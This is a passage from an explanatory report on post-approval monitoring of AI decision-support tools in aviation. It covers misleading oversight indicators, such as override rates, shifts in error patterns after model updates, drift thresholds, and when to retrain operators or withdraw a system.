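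Airlines and air traffic service providers can build on existing processes. Airlines with certain large aeroplanes must already run a flight data monitoring programme, which analyses recordings from routine flights. Regulation (EU) 2017/373 requires air traffic service providers to define monitoring criteria when they assess a change to their systems.

Suppose an airline finds that a camera-based landing display switched off its guidance on 14 approaches last month, mostly in the evening at one airport. Crews went around on 13 of them and continued the other. Before an accident happens, the airline could ask the crew that continued why they did so, prohibit evening use of the display at that airport, and alert the manufacturer.

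Investigators start from a known outcome, such as an aircraft lining up with a taxiway. They want to know what the display showed, what the pilots said and whether communication between the pilots and the system had broken down. Airborne systems need a crash-protected memory for these investigations, but not for routine monitoring. The official investigation aims to prevent further accidents, not to decide who was at fault.

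Under EASA's Objective ET-05, the applicant should also tell operators when they are using an AI system and what personal data it records. If pilots expect a manager to question every override, they may override less often, which could improve the figures while making safety worse. EASA also wants organisations to have a process for operators to report problems. A pilot can then report that the advice looked wrong but there was no time to check, which no automatic log would capture.

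### Three indicators and how they mislead

To count how often a system gives wrong advice, somebody has to know which advice was wrong. With ISA, the actual landing time is available within minutes, so software can compare it with the estimate. With a diversion assistant, nobody finds out how the flight would have gone at the airport the crew didn't choose, so experts have to judge the advice, preferably without knowing the crew's choice.

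**Acceptance of wrong advice** is the most useful indicator, but an airline can easily underestimate it. Suppose operators receive 100 wrong recommendations, reject 60 and accept 40. Analysts review every rejection and find all 60 errors, but they discover only ten of the accepted errors because most cause no trouble. They therefore know of 70 wrong recommendations, ten of which were accepted, and calculate an acceptance rate of 14% instead of the true 40%. To correct this, analysts should also review a random sample of accepted advice.

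**The override rate** can stay the same while the situation gets much worse, as in this invented example.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong ones overridden | 18 | 20 |
| Right ones overridden | 22 | 20 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong ones accepted | 2 | 40 |

A manager who saw only the override rate would conclude that nothing had changed.

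**Time to override** covers only the operators who respond, so the average can appear to improve when fewer of them do. Suppose five controllers reject a change after four seconds and five after eight, an average of six seconds. If the slower five are too busy to respond the next month, the average falls to four seconds.

Recurrent simulator training gives a clearer measure of whether crews catch the AI's errors, because the instructor knows which advice is wrong. It can also produce far more data than an approval trial. An airline with 200 crews that gives each crew one unannounced error every six months gets 400 results a year. However, pilots will tell their colleagues which errors they were given and will come to expect one at every check, so instructors should vary the errors and leave them out of some sessions.

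### When a correct understanding goes out of date

A model update can make operators' knowledge of the system wrong even if it improves the model. Suppose controllers know that a sequencing tool is less reliable when a runway exit is closed, so they catch 90% of its errors then. They have learned to trust it in strong headwinds, so they catch only 20% of its errors in those conditions. An update then halves the total number of errors but changes the conditions in which they occur.

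| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with an exit closed | 90 | 10 |
| Errors in strong headwinds | 10 | 40 |
| Total errors | 100 | 50 |
| Errors that controllers miss | 17 | 33 |

The updated tool makes half as many errors as the previous version, but controllers miss nearly twice as many errors as they did before. Developers can look for this problem by running both versions on the same recorded cases and listing those that only the new version gets wrong. If these cases share a condition that operators can recognise, operators need to practise handling them before the update goes live.

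EASA expects that authorities may need new criteria for deciding whether a change to an approved AI design is major or minor. One criterion should be whether the change affects what operators need to know, since even a small software change could make a large difference to them. The display should also show which version is in use, especially if an airline updates its fleet gradually and pilots move between old and new versions.

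Operators' understanding can also become outdated when the model stays the same but its operating conditions change. For example, an airport might open a new runway exit, or an airline might replace its propeller aircraft with faster jets. Engineers call a gradual change in a model's inputs "drift". Under objectives SA-02 and SA-03, the applicant decides which data to record, then sets metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to check that the design assumptions still hold. EASA gives the operational design domain (ODD) as a typical example of such an assumption. If the safety case assumes that crews catch 90% of errors, that assumption should be checked too.

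The number of errors that should trigger an alarm depends on how often people use the system. Suppose a tower gets 12,000 recommendations a month and expects one in 1,000 to be wrong, or 12 a month. If the errors are independent and analysts find them all, an alarm set at 20 errors a month would go off by chance about once in four years. If the error rate doubled, the alarm would go off in about four months out of five.

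If an airline's crews use a diversion assistant 20 times a month and 1% of its advice is wrong, the airline can expect one error every five months, and a doubling of the error rate could go unnoticed for years. The manufacturer could combine data from 50 such airlines and expect ten errors a month, enough to spot a large change fairly quickly.

Retraining the model on operational data carries another risk. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which poor human oversight affects the training of later systems. If ISA's developers assumed that every sequence controllers accepted was correct, the next version would be trained to imitate the errors that controllers missed.

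### When to retrain and when to withdraw

EASA leaves the applicant to set the thresholds. The responses below are suggestions.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| An update moves errors into conditions where operators trust the system | Brief operators and let them practise before release |
| A few operators miss an error that most others catch | Retrain those operators |
| Many trained operators miss the same error | Redesign the display or the system, and restrict its use until then |
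| Errors exceed the threshold in one recognisable condition | Prohibit use in that condition |
| Errors exceed the threshold with no clear pattern | Withdraw the system until developers find the cause |
| A dangerous output leaves operators no time to correct it | Withdraw that version everywhere |

Organisations will be tempted to choose retraining over redesign because it is usually cheaper and lets the system stay in service. The FAA ordered an expanded pilot procedure after the first 737 MAX crash, but it did not prevent the second.

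Withdrawing an AI tool is practical only if operators can do the work themselves. If a tower's controllers have not sequenced a busy hour unaided for two years, the tower cannot safely switch off its assistant and keep handling traffic at the same rate. The same is true of the traffic managers who use the FAA's SMART. Each organisation should therefore establish how much traffic its staff can handle without the tool, have them practise at that level, and be ready to reduce traffic to that level as soon as it withdraws the tool.
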